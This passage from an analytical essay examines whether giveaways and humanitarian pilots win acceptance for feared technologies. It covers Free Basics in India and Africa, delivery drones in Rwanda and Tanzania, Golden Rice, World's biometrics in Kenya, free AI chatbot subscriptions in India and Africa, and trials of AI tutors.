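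Opponents replied that this was a lesser internet. On the internet, users can also publish, and anyone can start a website without asking an operator. Save the Internet told TRAI that access to one service was "by definition not access to the Internet". People on a free service can't visit a new Indian website unless it joins, and its owner may have to adapt it to Facebook's technical rules first. Fortune (2015) reported that the coalition also objected that customers who paid for data could still use Free Basics for free, so its partners would have an advantage with them too.

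Save the Internet, which did not oppose free data as such, argued that poor people did not have to choose between limited access and none, because operators could offer free or cheap access to the whole internet. Whether it was right depends partly on what an operator would do after a ban. If the operator spent the same money on data that customers could use for any site, poor customers would lose little and gain more choice, but if it stopped giving anything away, they would lose the only access they had.

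The two sides also disagreed about whether free users moved on to the full internet. Zuckerberg wrote that half of the people who first went online with Free Basics were paying for full access within 30 days. Facebook's filing said that more than half of all Free Basics users, including those already online, had paid access within a month of signing up. Because most users of such services were already online, the filing's figure could be true even if Free Basics persuaded nobody to buy data. None of the operators who spoke to BuzzFeed News could confirm Zuckerberg's figure.

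Facebook later weakened its case against a daily data allowance by launching Discover, whose text-only pages used little data. But Discover didn't exist in 2016, so TRAI could not have treated it as a proven alternative.

### Jio and cheap data

In mid-2015, according to TRAI, India had about 300 million mobile internet subscribers, a quarter of all its mobile subscribers. More than two-thirds of them were on slow 2G networks and used an average of 200 megabytes a month, while the 92 million on 3G used about 800.

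In September 2016, seven months after the ban, Reliance Jio opened a nationwide 4G network and gave away calls and data until the following spring. Its rivals complained to the authorities but also cut their prices. Within a few years, Indian mobile data was among the cheapest in the world, and hundreds of millions more people had gone online. Jio's offer did not break TRAI's rule, because customers could use the data on any website.

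The ban probably wasn't the main reason for Jio's price cuts, despite the timing, because Jio had committed itself long before. Its network had already cost some $14 billion when TRAI issued its rule, according to the World Economic Forum (2016). A company with an expensive new network and no customers has good reason to cut prices whatever the law on zero-rating. The ban may have helped a little by stopping established operators from responding with free access to selected apps, but we can't observe what would have happened in India without it.

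The ban may still have harmed some people who would have used Free Basics in 2016. Some may have had to wait for Jio, and others may not have owned a phone that worked on its network. But the ban did not keep a billion Indians offline, as had been feared. Facebook also continued its work on access in India within the new rule, through Express Wi-Fi hotspots that gave customers the whole internet.

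### A quiet expansion in Africa

In July 2019, Facebook claimed on its website that Free Basics was available in 30 African countries, but it had neglected the site for years. Nothias checked by visiting the Free Basics address through a virtual private network (VPN), which made his computer appear to be in almost every African country in turn. The page listed the local operators where the service was available and redirected him to a general Facebook site where it wasn't.

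He found Free Basics in 28 countries. It had ended in Chad, Congo and Morocco, and Egypt had banned it, so it had been available in 32 countries at some point. In another four, Facebook or an operator had announced the service but never launched it. The official list left out Botswana, where it was available, and several operators that offered it in other countries. This method is a good test of availability, but it doesn't measure how many people used the service or what they thought of it.

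The press paid little attention to this expansion. Nothias counted stories about Free Basics and Internet.org in some 1,500 English-language news sources from 2013 to 2019. India was the main focus of 62% of the stories, and Nigeria, the most covered African country, was the main focus of 5%. Coverage in these sources fell sharply after the Indian ban. The count probably misses a lot of debate in French, Arabic, Portuguese and African languages.

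Facebook contributed to the silence by no longer running large publicity campaigns for the service, and by 2019 it had stopped disclosing how many people used it. When Zuckerberg visited Nigeria and Kenya in August 2016, he met programmers and entrepreneurs, whereas in India he had visited a rural town. Asked about opposition, he said Africa was "the opposite" of India.

Facebook also worked more closely with nonprofits. In November 2015, during the Indian dispute, it started a program with the Praekelt Foundation, a South African nonprofit, to help 100 organizations adapt their websites for Free Basics, including the World Food Programme, Save the Children and the fact-checking group Africa Check. In 2019 Facebook joined more than 20 organizations in 15 African countries for a campaign on internet safety. One of them was Paradigm Initiative, a Nigerian digital rights group that might otherwise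 have criticized the company.

These ties gave nonprofits a reason to value Free Basics, but Nothias does not show that any group dropped its objections because of them. Most of the organizations in the Praekelt program worked on subjects such as health or education and might never have campaigned about data prices. The 2019 campaign came too late to explain why there was so little protest in 2016.

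A more convincing explanation is that African activists had other priorities, such as fighting internet shutdowns. Governments restricted internet access during about a third of elections in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016, and Cameroon later shut down the internet for 230 days. Sherifah Tumusiime, a Ugandan entrepreneur, had planned to write a blog post about the dangers of Free Basics. But her government blocked social media and mobile money on election day, February 18, 2016, ten days after TRAI issued its rule, and she wrote about that instead.

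Governments, too, had concerns besides fairness to other websites. Egypt reportedly banned Free Basics because Facebook refused to let the government spy on users. A representative of Facebook's Egyptian partner told BuzzFeed News that few customers had complained when the service stopped. Nothias thinks political repression probably also explains why Free Basics never launched in Uganda and Zimbabwe.

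At the time of Nothias's study, no African country had network neutrality rules. Free Basics spread mostly because nobody with authority objected. That is a weak form of acceptance, because a regulator who has never examined a service may still turn against it, while one who has examined and approved it will probably defend that decision.

### Which explanation fits?

Unlike most African countries, India had organized opposition to Free Basics, a large technology industry and a regulator with clear power over prices. These differences could explain the ban. The cost of data may also have mattered.

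The sequence of events in India supports the first explanation. TRAI had been able to act against discriminatory prices since 1999, so its legal powers can't explain why it did so in 2016. By then, operators were making more of these offers and a campaign had turned them into a national issue. *Facing up to Facebook*, a study of 1,752 articles from 100 media outlets, attributes the outcome to the combination of digital activism, independent regulation and the mass media. It also found that Internet.org had received a warm welcome in India at first.

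The influence of Indian technology companies is hard to separate from that of the campaign. The founders of 457 start-ups filed comments against zero-rating, and many of the activists worked in the industry. Prasad's *Ascendant India, Digital India* (2017) argues that the activists won because of their privileged place in a country that thinks of itself as high-tech and global. Vota (2016), a critic of the ban, also called them a digital elite, but thought they had won at the expense of the poor. Flipkart was willing to join Airtel Zero until its customers objected, which suggests that companies did not lead the opposition from the start.

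Activists and start-ups were not enough to get Free Basics banned. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had both, and groups from all three signed an open letter to Zuckerberg in 2015 criticizing Internet.org. But campaigners there had more urgent problems, and Facebook had learned from India to avoid a public fight.

A capable regulator probably helped India ban Free Basics. The regulator invited outside arguments and published its reasons, which gave campaigners a decision to influence. This openness is separate from the power to block a service, which Egypt used to stop Free Basics without network neutrality rules or a public consultation. Nothias did not compare how open African regulators were, so his evidence can't show how many of them would have responded to a similar campaign.

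Data prices are the least convincing explanation for India's decision. Cheap data arrived only after the ban, and TRAI treated the number of people still offline as a reason to forbid zero-rating. In Africa, researchers used high prices as an argument for allowing it. Prices may still help explain why African activists hesitated, since a ban would have raised costs for poor people who already relied on free services. But there may have been few such people. Gillwald told ITWeb Africa that, given the controversy, it was surprising how few people in the African countries studied used or depended on zero-rated data.

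A useful comparison would include Chile and the Netherlands, which banned zero-rating before India did, and similar countries that considered a ban and decided against it. The Dutch ban shows that a country doesn't need to be poor, or to have a billion people offline, to reach the same decision as India. Comparing African countries with one another wouldn't answer the question, because none of them had banned Free Basics to protect network neutrality.

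## Does a humanitarian first use make a feared technology acceptable?

Free Basics spread through much of Africa because hardly anyone with authority objected. Delivery drones, however, faced resistance in rich countries, where many people associated them with war and spying, and aviation authorities rarely let them fly beyond the operator's sight. Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a legal scholar at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thought humanitarian work in Africa gave the industry a way to reduce this resistance.

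### Drones in search of a good cause

In *African Drone Stories* (2015), Sandvik argued that companies and the media presented drones and Africa as solutions to each other's problems. Drones would make up for Africa's bad roads and weak health services, while Africa would give the industry open airspace for test flights and uses that few people could oppose. Sandvik thought these uses were central to making drones legitimate in richer countries. In a shorter version of the argument, *New Developments in Drone Proliferation* (2016), Sandvik described the audience as "a skeptical global public".

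Sandvik had good evidence of what the industry wanted. In 2012, a British trade group recommended that drones flown in Britain be brightly painted and carry humanitarian advertisements, to distance them from military drones. Jonathan Ledgard, who promoted cargo drones for Africa, expected the first ones to carry "units of blood to keep alive children who otherwise would perish". He expected larger ones to follow, and suggested that drones might one day carry 40% of African trade. *Do no harm* (2017), which Sandvik wrote with Katja Lindskov Jacobsen and Sean McDonald, quotes a founder of the American drone company Zipline, who thought it "basically inevitable" that saving thousands of lives safely would speed up the adoption of drones in the United States.

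Drones can get this kind of publicity from proposals alone. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, commentators proposed using them to carry medicine to infected areas. But no cure existed, the disease was spreading mainly in cities, and one aid specialist pointed out that a motorbike could make any delivery within a drone's range more efficiently.

The strategy works only if a sympathetic use improves people's opinion of drones, that opinion carries over to other uses, such as shopping deliveries, and regulators treat flights abroad as evidence of safety at home. Sandvik tested none of this. She described her article as a set of observations from her contact with industry, researchers and the public, so it is better evidence of what the companies hoped for than of whether they succeeded.

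### What people will accept drones for

Americans judge drones largely by their purpose. In a 2012 Monmouth University poll, 80% supported using drones for search and rescue, but only 23% supported using them to issue speeding tickets. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 63% thought that letting personal and commercial drones fly through most American airspace would be a change for the worse.

These polls show that many people approve of one use while rejecting another, but not whether hearing about rescues makes people more willing to accept other uses. Lisa PytlikZillig and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of a drone's purpose more directly in *A Drone by Any Other Name*, a US survey experiment. Support depended on the purpose, how trustworthy the drone's user seemed and how the researchers framed the question, but not on whether they used another word for "drone".

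A general question about drones can therefore be misleading. Suppose half of the respondents picture a rescue and the other half picture a speeding ticket. If their answers match Monmouth's figures, about 52% will approve of drones. If news from Africa then leads 80% of people to picture something like a rescue, approval will rise to 69%, although nobody has changed their mind about speeding tickets. A company could still face the same opposition when it applied to deliver food by drone.

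Distrust can also spread from military drones to humanitarian ones. Faine Greenwood, a drone consultant, says in *Technology alone won't launch 'drones for good' from pilots to progress* (Cheney, 2019) that many people don't distinguish between the two. In the eastern Congo, where the United Nations flew surveillance drones, aid groups complained that nobody had explained the flights properly and that local people assumed they were military.

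### A small request before a large one

Psychologists have studied a similar strategy, the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request before a large one. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked people in Palo Alto, California, to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yards. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. Of those whom a different researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. Of those first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, 47% agreed, even though the petition had nothing to do with driving.

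Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small favor come to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things. But their groups had only about two dozen people each, and later experiments usually found much weaker effects. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies in it found no effect or the opposite one. Later reviews found that the technique works less well if people are paid for the first favor, since they can then explain their behavior by the payment.

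The experiment doesn't closely match Sandvik's argument, because an American who reads about blood deliveries in Rwanda hasn't agreed to anything. It may be more relevant to aviation officials who have approved medical flights, since they have taken a first step themselves and might find it awkward to refuse the next application. But unlike a person deciding about a yard sign, they have legal duties and staff who check safety data.

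### Blood deliveries in Rwanda

Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016. *Making space for drones* (Lockhart, While and colleagues, 2021) traces the project to Ledgard, who had access to President Paul Kagame. The government agreed to pay a third of the cost of Ledgard's own plan, but he couldn't raise the rest. Zipline then approached the government through him and got a three-month trial, followed by a one-year contract that the government later extended. The government pays Zipline for the deliveries, so the service is commercial rather than a gift.

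Hospitals order blood from Zipline by phone, email or WhatsApp. Its drones take off from a slingshot, drop their packages by parachute and return to base. By 2019, Zipline had made over 11,000 flights in Rwanda, co-founder Keenan Wyrobek said in an interview for AirlineRatings' *African drones pave the way to an autonomous future*.

Lockhart and colleagues report that the flights cut the share of stored blood products going to waste from 6% to 0.3%, because hospitals no longer had to keep as much in stock. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Global Health*, Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues analyzed 12,733 orders and found that the average drone delivery took about 50 minutes, 79 minutes less than the estimated time by road. They also found that the number of blood units that expired fell by about seven a month, or 67% after a year.

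It is harder to establish whether patients also did better. Faster delivery matters most when a woman is bleeding heavily after childbirth and the hospital has run out of her blood type. A working paper by Harriet Jeon, Claudio Lucarelli and colleagues linked the drones to a fall of about half in hospital deaths from such bleeding. The study was not a randomized trial, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. A Rwandan medical official told Lockhart and colleagues that the drones mostly supplemented the existing blood supply system, and they cost more than delivery by road. When Zipline expanded to Ghana in 2019, critics argued that the money would do more good elsewhere in the health system, for example on ambulances.

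The service also changed Rwanda's drone rules. Regulators at first classified Zipline's drones as state aircraft and gradually let the company operate more independently. In 2018, new regulations allowed other commercial operators to apply for flights beyond the pilot's sight. This is the clearest case in which humanitarian flights made officials more willing to permit drones in general. But Kagame's government already wanted Rwanda to be known for new technology, so it might have changed the rules without Zipline.

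Lockhart and colleagues also dispute the idea that Africa is an unregulated place for foreign companies to experiment. In Rwanda, the authorities may shoot down a drone that flies without permission. A Zipline representative said that planning and approval would have taken five to ten years in most countries. In Rwanda they took less than two, which the representative attributed to close coordination within the government.

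### Did African flights count in the United States?

Zipline's first American deliveries were also medical. In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it began carrying supplies for Novant Health, a hospital group in North Carolina. According to the Federal Register's *Petition for Exemption* (2020), the company then asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for exemptions to deliver medical cargo under the rules for air carriers. It began flying for Walmart in Arkansas in November 2021, according to its 2022 announcement of its air carrier certificate. People in these states who came to trust Zipline may have done so because of its work with a local hospital rather than its work in Rwanda.

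In September 2023, the FAA let Zipline make commercial deliveries around Salt Lake City and Bentonville, Arkansas, without ground observers watching for other aircraft. The FAA found that Zipline's request was similar "in all material respects" to one it had already approved from UPS Flight Forward, a drone subsidiary of UPS. It also found that the same reasons applied to Zipline and that the exemption was in the public interest, according to its letter, quoted in *FAA Authorizes Zipline for Drone Delivery Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (McNabb, 2023). The FAA did not mention flights in Africa in any of these findings.

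UPS relied heavily on American experience to make its case to the FAA. The company wanted to replace its observers with ground radar, according to the FAA's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). It told the FAA that it had completed more than 10,000 flights, and it had tested the radar in stages with Raytheon, the radar's manufacturer. Its drone came from Matternet, a Californian company that had earlier tested drones in Lesotho and Malawi. Those tests may have helped Matternet build a better aircraft, but UPS still had to show that its own system was safe.

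The Air Line Pilots Association and the National Agricultural Aviation Association, whose members share the sky with drones, opposed Zipline's request, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Authorizes Zipline for BVLOS Flights*. They said they hadn't seen enough data to judge its safety. Zipline had by then made more than 750,000 deliveries around the world, but its long record abroad did not reassure them. The FAA approved the request anyway, but only until September 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Zipline secures key operational approval for drone package deliveries*.

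The African flights could still have helped indirectly. Zipline reported testing its system for avoiding other aircraft both in test encounters and over tens of thousands of miles of flying "around the globe". Daily flights in Rwanda also gave its engineers practice in working with air traffic control. The company used Africa in its publicity too. When it announced the American approval, it told readers about blood for Rwandan surgeons and school supplies for Ghanaian children cut off by floods.

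The FAA sometimes gives weight to foreign flights. When it certified Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent, in April 2019, it cited thousands of safe flights in Australia. Wing had built that record in a rich country without a humanitarian project, by delivering goods such as coffee and takeout food in and around Canberra. The flights seem to have counted because the FAA could check the record.

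The FAA has since expanded drone delivery permissions quickly. Its *Final Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2022) covered about 20 Zipline flights a day, all in daylight, from the company's base in North Carolina. The *Reevaluation of the 2022 Final Environmental Assessment* (2026) considered up to 400 deliveries a day around Pea Ridge, Arkansas, at any hour. By then the agency had years of American flights to examine, so the effect of the African record is even harder to isolate.

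### Tanzania says no

Tanzania is a more direct test of whether a humanitarian demonstration can persuade a regulator. Drone mapping projects had thrived there with World Bank support, and by 2018 the bank and its partners hoped to win permission for drone deliveries to remote communities around Lake Victoria.

The organizers invited 280 people, including regulators from nine African countries, to a three-day event in Mwanza, Tanzania, in October 2018. Drone companies had to fly their aircraft beyond the pilot's sight along a 22-kilometer corridor to an island. Lockhart and colleagues report that the organizers wanted to make the event symbolically "too big to fail" so that Tanzania's regulators would feel pressure to cooperate.

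The regulators permitted the event, but it didn't change their minds. They concluded that few drone operators understood aviation, and some regulators became more convinced that the industry saw safety rules as an obstacle. Six weeks later, Tanzania published stricter regulations, and the organizers moved their next event to Rwanda. An earlier proposal for a government-funded Zipline network in Tanzania had also failed.

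Rwanda and Tanzania heard similar promises about saving lives. Rwanda's president wanted the project and had firm control over the agencies involved. In Tanzania, several agencies shared authority, and the aviation regulator worried that it lacked the capacity to supervise deliveries. The project's humanitarian purpose could not make up for the regulator having only one radar station, which covered a quarter of the country's airspace.

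### What Malawi's pilots left behind

Malawi went further than Rwanda in inviting companies to experiment. In December 2016, its government and UNICEF announced Africa's first corridor for testing humanitarian drones. *Malawi launches Africa's first humanitarian drone testing corridor* (Cheney, 2016) reported that companies would be able to test drones there for taking images, providing connectivity and carrying goods.

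UNICEF estimated that about 10,000 Malawian children died of HIV-related diseases in 2014, and slow transport delayed the testing of blood samples. But by May 2019, experts told Cheney, the corridor had attracted drone operators but not enough flights to make a real difference to health care. Matternet, for example, had tested a drone with simulated blood samples in Malawi, then turned its attention to Switzerland and the United States.

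It may be reasonable to abandon a trial that shows a service to be impractical, but in Malawi even useful lessons were getting lost. Olivier Defawe of VillageReach, a health organization that worked on the corridor, complained that operators were "constantly repeating and learning the same thing" because they had no safe way to share their failures. Most drones could also carry goods only one way, while clinics needed to receive supplies and send out samples. Joanie Robertson of PATH, another health organization, added that donors could start a project but governments would have to pay to keep it going.

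A pilot can therefore remain useful to the company after it stops helping the country. Matternet could take its test results to Switzerland, but they didn't help a Malawian clinic once the drones had gone. Rwanda did better because it signed a contract for a continuing service and paid for the deliveries.

### When does aid become an experiment?

*Do no harm* calls the use of untested methods on people in emergencies "humanitarian experimentation." Aid work always involves uncertainty, but an unproven method adds to the risks people already face. The article argues that the word "innovation" hides this added risk, and that aid agencies often skip the proof of benefit and the study of possible harms that other industries require before using a new technology widely.

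Consent is a particular problem. A refugee who needs food can hardly refuse to be fingerprinted if she must register to get it. Delivery drones also affect people who never order anything, such as those who live under their routes. Before its first official test flight in Malawi's capital, Lilongwe, Matternet spent only a week adapting its drones to the area and making sure they could fly safely over crowded neighborhoods. In a separate trial in Papua New Guinea, it lost two of six prototypes.

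Experiments can do harm even without a physical accident. During the Ebola epidemic, aid organizations sought mobile phone records to trace who had been in contact with whom. Such records give only a phone's approximate location, while Ebola spreads through bodily fluids, so they couldn't show who had infected whom. *Do no harm* argues that the effort exposed sensitive data, probably broke the law and used time and money that the response needed.

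A technology can create risks even when it works. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, has used fingerprint and iris scans in more than 125 places. In Kenya, network failures delayed or canceled food distribution in refugee camps. When the system did work, staff compared refugees' data with a national database of Kenyans, which could expose refugees to new kinds of surveillance.

Supporters of humanitarian drones reply that if a drone can bring blood in 50 minutes instead of two hours, people may die during a long approval process. This argument is strong where the drone is the best available option. *Do no harm* objects that promoters often present the choice as drones or nothing, when the same money could pay for motorbikes, refrigerators or nurses.

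### Golden Rice

Golden Rice had a stronger humanitarian purpose than most drones, but it still met fierce opposition. In 2000, the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had genetically engineered rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, many of whom later die. That July, *Time* put Potrykus on its cover with the claim that the rice could save a million children a year. The license let farmers in developing countries who earned less than $10,000 a year grow the rice and save its seed without paying royalties.

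Greenpeace and other critics called Golden Rice a Trojan horse that would open the way for other genetically modified crops. They expected the same carry-over that Sandvik describes, which was one reason they fought it so hard. They might have considered an ordinary commercial crop less important to stop. In 2013, activists tore up a field trial in the Philippines.

Golden Rice researchers also damaged their own case with a 2008 trial in which they fed the rice to schoolchildren in the Chinese province of Hunan. They could not later show that all the parents were fully informed, and Chinese officials found that the researchers had not told families the rice was genetically modified. The journal that published the results retracted them in 2015 for these ethical failings, not for errors in the data.

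In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially, but its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024 because it saw no scientific consensus on the crop's safety. Opposition explains only part of the delay, since the first version contained too little beta-carotene and breeders needed years to produce good local varieties. Still, by 2003 Filipino farmers were already growing genetically modified corn that companies sold for profit, 18 years before the humanitarian crop was approved.

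### World's iris scans in Kenya

Worldcoin, renamed World in 2024, also presented itself as humanitarian by promising a basic income. Aid agencies had used biometric registration in Kenya for years before Worldcoin arrived there. *Do no harm* had argued that such "humanitarian success stories" encouraged the spread of biometrics beyond refugee camps.

In Kenya, this history did not protect the company. In May 2023, the data protection regulator told World's parent company to stop collecting data. When large crowds turned up for scans that summer, the government suspended the project within days. In May 2025, the High Court ordered the company to delete the data it had collected and barred it from collecting more without a proper assessment of the risks and valid consent. Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong had also ordered the company to stop scanning.

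The payment probably reduced any public acceptance the humanitarian story had gained, since people who queued for the tokens could say they had come for the money. Kenya's government kept using biometrics itself, which fits PytlikZillig's finding that support depends on who uses a technology and for what purpose.

Golden Rice and World show that a benevolent purpose is not enough to secure acceptance, but two failures can't show that it never helps. Zipline's record is more encouraging for the industry. Rwanda opened its rules to other operators after the blood flights, and investors valued Zipline at $1.2 billion in 2019. David Sarley of the Gates Foundation, which had also invested, pointed to the company's safety record. These regulators and funders had dealt with Zipline directly or studied its operations. There is much weaker evidence that its work in Africa changed the minds of the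 wider American public, mainly statements by companies and lobbyists who hoped it would.

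## What are AI companies giving away, and does it help the recipients?

Anyone with a phone can try an AI chatbot and form an opinion of it, whereas few Americans have seen a blood delivery in Rwanda. Since mid-2025, AI companies have given free subscriptions to phone customers in India, students in Africa and researchers at leading universities. Randomized trials show that AI can help people in poor countries when teachers guide its use. No comparable evidence exists for the free subscriptions, and the companies have published little about what users did when the free periods ended.

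### The main offers

Most of these companies already had a free chatbot, so the offers gave people better models and higher limits rather than their first access to AI.

| Offer | Start | Who could get it | Free period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro through the operator Airtel | July 2025 | Airtel's customers in India | 12 months |
| Google AI Pro through the operator Jio | October 2025 | Jio customers with a suitable 5G plan | 18 months |
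| ChatGPT Go | November 4, 2025 | Users in India who signed up | 12 months |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | July 29, 2026 | 100,000 researchers at selected institutions | Through 2027 |
| Google AI Plus | August 2026 | Students in 27 African countries | 12 months |

OpenAI had sold ChatGPT Go in India since August 2025. Inc42's *Jio Moment In AI Race?* reports that subscribers could send ten times as many messages as users of the free version, and that the chatbot's memory was twice as large. OpenAI timed the free year to begin with its first developer event in India, according to Bloomberg.

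Google worked with Jio's parent company, Reliance. Google says the plan included the Gemini 2.5 Pro model, higher limits for making images and videos, and two terabytes of storage for photos, email and files. Chouhan (2026), in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*, values the 18-month plan at 35,100 rupees. That is 1,950 rupees a month, almost five times the price of ChatGPT Go.

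Perplexity, a smaller American company that makes an AI search engine, offered a free year worth about 17,000 rupees, according to Outlook Business' *AI Giants' India Push*. Airtel had the exclusive right to offer it in India, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*, and Perplexity had similar partnerships with more than 25 operators around the world.

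The recipients live in poor or middle-income countries but are mostly not the poorest people there. Jio at first limited its offer to customers aged 18 to 25 with an unlimited 5G plan, and later dropped the age limit but kept the plan requirement. Outlook Business reports that rural India had only about 46 internet subscribers per 100 people in 2025. *Google opens AI Plus to African students free for a year* (Patel, 2026) describes an offer for students in higher education, which only about one in ten young people in sub-Saharan Africa enters.

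The offer to researchers has even less to do with poverty. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that participants get OpenAI's most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, they must work at universities or colleges with high research activity. The first institutions included the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the École normale supérieure in Paris. OpenAI planned to start with 10,000 people in the summer of 2026. Each researcher can invite four colleagues, who count toward the 100,000 total, so 20,000 successful applications could fill the program.

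### What the companies say and what they may gain

OpenAI says the benefits of advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". The program extends access beyond AI companies, but its rules favor universities that already have money and equipment. A biologist at a small college in Malawi is less likely to qualify than one at Princeton, but might gain more from free access.

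Researchers are also useful customers because they can tell OpenAI where its models fail, and they train students who may later use the same tools at work. Outlook Business describes the program as part of a strategy to embed OpenAI's technology in research. Some of these researchers will also advise governments on AI. The American studies of corporate giving are a reason to ask those researchers to disclose their free access, though there is no evidence that the access has changed anyone's advice.

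Analysts emphasized the data that companies could collect in India. Mohammad Faisal of the research firm TechArc told Outlook Business that companies were mainly trying to learn about Indian users, and that "monetisation will follow later". Each additional user usually teaches a company less than the last, but India has so many languages and dialects that the millionth user there may still reveal something new. OpenAI may train its models on ordinary ChatGPT Go users' chats unless they opt out, but by default it does not train on the academic researchers' data.

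The partners had their own reasons for the deal. Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* explains that a subscription that seems valuable gives Airtel's more than 360 million customers a reason to stay. Airtel could offer it at little cost. Nikhil Pahwa, who had campaigned against Free Basics, thought the deal would keep Perplexity "in the game" and help it raise money. In an interview carried by Scroll.in, he said Perplexity was less famous than ChatGPT and had nothing like WhatsApp for reaching people. Free users can therefore be valuable to a start-up before they pay, because investors also consider the number of users.

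OpenAI gave up little revenue by making ChatGPT Go free in India. Inc42 cites an estimate by Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, that Indians had spent $8 million on ChatGPT subscriptions since 2023, while Americans had spent $330 million. At $20 a month, $8 million would pay for about 17,000 people to have the standard subscription for two years.

Faisal thought that even if only 10% or 20% of India's digital users eventually paid, AI companies would gain hundreds of millions of customers. India had about a billion internet subscriptions, so 10% would be about 100 million. But one person may have more than one subscription, and several companies would share those customers. The percentage is also a guess, and past spending suggests that reaching 10% would require a much lower price, a much more useful product, or both.

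The cost of running the models matters as much as the number of people who pay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how*, argues that OpenAI could afford the researcher program because it had cut the cost of running its AI agents. OpenAI had also used one of its own models to make its code more efficient. As the earlier break-even example suggests, cheaper computing could make a free year profitable in countries where few people subscribe, but OpenAI has not published what it costs to serve a free user.

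### What happened when the free year ended?

The free year ended in July 2026 for the first Airtel customers and on November 4 for the first ChatGPT Go users. Jio's earliest customers have until the spring of 2027. As of early December 2026, there are no public figures for how many ChatGPT Go or Perplexity users paid, canceled or moved to a rival. Those figures would be the most direct test of the claim that free AI captures a market, which is unproven without them.

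ChatGPT did gain many Indian users during the free year. Prabhjeet Singh, OpenAI's managing director for India, said in November that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and that its weekly users had doubled since January. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that he gave no totals. He also said it was difficult to turn use into paid subscriptions. He attributed the growth to people finding the chatbot relevant and useful, but ChatGPT Go was free to many of them throughout the period, so the growth can't show whether they would pay full price.

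OpenAI also tried to keep some users with discounts. Kanchwala reports in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* that some people who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month, a quarter of the normal price. The offer could appear after they complained about the price in a survey and chose Gemini as their alternative. A company would have little reason to make such an offer to customers who were unlikely to leave. But many subscription companies do this, and a few cheap months may give users time to form a habit.

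Advertising has made the capture claim harder to test. On August 27, 2026, ten weeks before the first free years ended, news outlets reported that OpenAI would show ads in India to adults on both the free version and ChatGPT Go. According to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*, the ads would appear below the chatbot's answers, clearly labeled, and users of more expensive plans would not see them. OpenAI said advertisers could not see users' chats or personal data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* reports that the company expected more than 50 brands to take part in the first week.

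With advertising, OpenAI can earn money from people who never subscribe. Suppose 10 million people take the free year. When it ends, 1 million pay, 6 million return to the free version, and 3 million move to Gemini. If each subscriber brings in 200 rupees a month after costs and each free user 20 from advertisements, OpenAI earns 200 million rupees a month from subscribers and 120 million from free users. OpenAI could say that it kept 70% of its users, while a critic could say that 90% refused to pay. The 3 million who left would be the best evidence on capture, because their move would show that leaving was practical.

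The first payments for ChatGPT Go will also include some from people who forgot to cancel before it renewed automatically. India's central bank requires a notice before automatic payments of this kind, which should reduce their number. A count of people still paying after three months would be more informative than one from the first week.

The storage in Google's offer may make it harder to leave. Someone who fills a terabyte with family photos during the free period will have far more than the 15 gigabytes that Google gives everyone. If they don't pay when the period ends, they can't back up new photos, and Gmail will stop receiving messages until they make room. Moving a chat history is much easier. Jio stopped offering the plan to new users in November 2026, as Chouhan reports, but the first recipients still have months before they must decide whether to pay.

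Competition has so far made it harder for any one AI company to lock in the people who receive free access. An Indian with a Jio plan could have Google AI Pro and ChatGPT Go for free at the same time and compare them. Chatbots also have weaker network effects than messaging apps, since a person's answers don't improve much when people they know use the same chatbot. The market is therefore less likely to tip toward one supplier, at least while several rich companies are willing to subsidize users.

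Many commentators compared the offers to Jio's own launch in 2016. Ankush Sabharwal, founder of the Indian AI company CoRover, told Inc42 that the comparison was wrong. He argued that Jio had solved a problem people already had, and that they kept using mobile internet even when prices changed. He didn't think chatbots were useful enough yet for most Indians to pay for them. He also doubted that the giveaways would hurt Indian model makers, because they mostly sold to businesses that wanted to keep their data on their own premises. Beerud Sheth of the messaging company Gupshup was more optimistic because he thought start-ups could build products for people who already knew how to use AI. Both could be right if Indians use AI widely through other companies' products but rarely subscribe to a chatbot.

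### AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Nigeria

Trials of AI tutors have had better results than the Peruvian laptop program. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a randomized trial in which teachers led the use of a Gemini tutor. Over eight weeks, this raised pupils' math scores by 0.26 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind described the gain as more than a year of typical progress, and found that stronger students gained most.

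Comparing the gain with a year of schooling can mislead. If pupils in a struggling school system normally gain 0.2 SD a year, 0.26 SD is more than a year's progress, even though many pupils may still be far behind the curriculum. The result is large for such a short program, but Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product. An independent team would also need to find out whether the gain lasts and whether teachers keep using the tutor well when nobody is studying them.

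*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank study, reports a 2024 randomized trial of a similar approach in an after-school program in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to study English. They met twice a week for six weeks, and teachers introduced the topics, suggested prompts and kept the students working.

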